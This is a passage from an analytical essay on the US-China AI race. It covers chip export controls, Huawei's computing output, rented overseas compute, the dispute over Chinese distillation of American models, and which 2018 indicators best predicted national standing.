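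China has plenty of electricity, which Ding's index did not include. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think China could narrow the gap partly by building so many power plants, and American developers do have trouble getting enough power. But electricity helps only if a country has chips to run on it. Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is weaker. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and expect export controls to keep it from catching up by 2030.

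The United States began these controls in October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machinery to make them. A year later it tightened the rules and banned sales of a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on that chip. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

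Chinese developers also got computing power from smuggled chips. After an American crackdown on smuggling in 2025, they increasingly rented Nvidia's chips in other countries, which was legal. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals too. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau responsible, announced it as a rule on "super intelligence technology", which is now the American government's term for AI and is unrelated to Bostrom's definition. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the buyer is American-owned.

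Moonshot AI depended heavily on rented chips. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) relays a report by The Information that most of the company's access to Nvidia chips was through data centres outside China, and that they were vital to training its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot has since dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. Chinese companies face obstacles from both Washington and their own government, which has been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips.

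The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building good models, but they do seem to have limited how much computing power those companies can use. Scarce computing power gave DeepSeek a strong reason to economise. The effect of the controls is hard to separate from the effect of Huawei's weaker technology, because the controls also keep Huawei from buying better manufacturing equipment.

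### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers have also trained on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. Hinton and two Google colleagues published a form of it in 2015 in which a new model learns to match the probabilities that an older one gives to every possible answer. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, so they collect answers to many questions and train on those as if people had written them. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers.

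In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale". OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models to build competing ones. Distillation also gives a company some of the benefit of computing power that export controls were supposed to deny it. In November Reuters reported that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had come closer to American ones.

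Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to the same Reuters report. They are right that it is standard. American companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the practice is not illegal in itself. The American companies also trained on other people's books and websites, often without permission, which weakens any objection on principle. But showing that distillation is common does not answer the complaint, which is about breaking a contract and evading restrictions.

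Parekh reports an estimate from internal discussions at DeepSeek in October. The company's researchers thought that the best Chinese models were three to six months behind, and that the gap could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper figure. DeepSeek's researchers had good reason to know, though their estimate was informal and reached the public second-hand. It suggests that distillation saves Chinese developers several months but is not the source of most of their models' ability. DeepSeek's R1, for example, owed much to reinforcement learning methods that the company developed itself.

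OpenAI and Anthropic have policed the practice more strictly since September, and Chinese researchers say the companies' newer models give worse answers to suspicious accounts. The next Chinese releases will therefore be a partial test of the estimate, although the new rule on rented chips took effect in the same season.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, people and data from what they get from America. The second group includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. A country that follows closely by learning from the leader's models might slow down if the leader did. The gap in months does not show how well China would do alone.

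### Which figures of 2018 were the best guide

Hardware was the best guide to which countries led. Ding wrote in March 2018 that catching up in AI chips might take China a long time, "if it happens at all", and eight years later chips are China's clearest weakness. An observer could have justified giving hardware more weight at the time. In April the American government cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American components and nearly put it out of business. In May OpenAI published its graph of training compute, which showed how much the leading projects depended on chips.

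But the hardware figures proved so accurate partly because the US government acted on them. Without export controls, Chinese companies would have bought Nvidia's chips as freely as anyone else, and China's small share of the semiconductor market might have mattered little.

Measures of the best researchers, such as citations and experience, also pointed to an American lead at the frontier. But they put Britain ahead of China, so they were less useful for predicting which country would come second. China's rising share of conference papers and its many engineers were better signs that it would become a strong second. The supercomputer rankings and the 2017 funding figures wrongly suggested that the United States and China were nearly tied in the computing power and money available for AI.

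A country's data was the worst guide to whether it would lead, because language models learned mainly from public writing, much of it in English, that a company in any country could download. Lee was right that no new method would replace deep learning in the next few years, but wrong to conclude that all that remained was to apply it. Researchers made large discoveries within deep learning, and America led in them, as Lee had said it would if another breakthrough came.

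Neither Lee's argument nor Ding's index accounted for distillation. Ding came closest when he observed that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the world's most advanced algorithms, but he did not try to quantify this.
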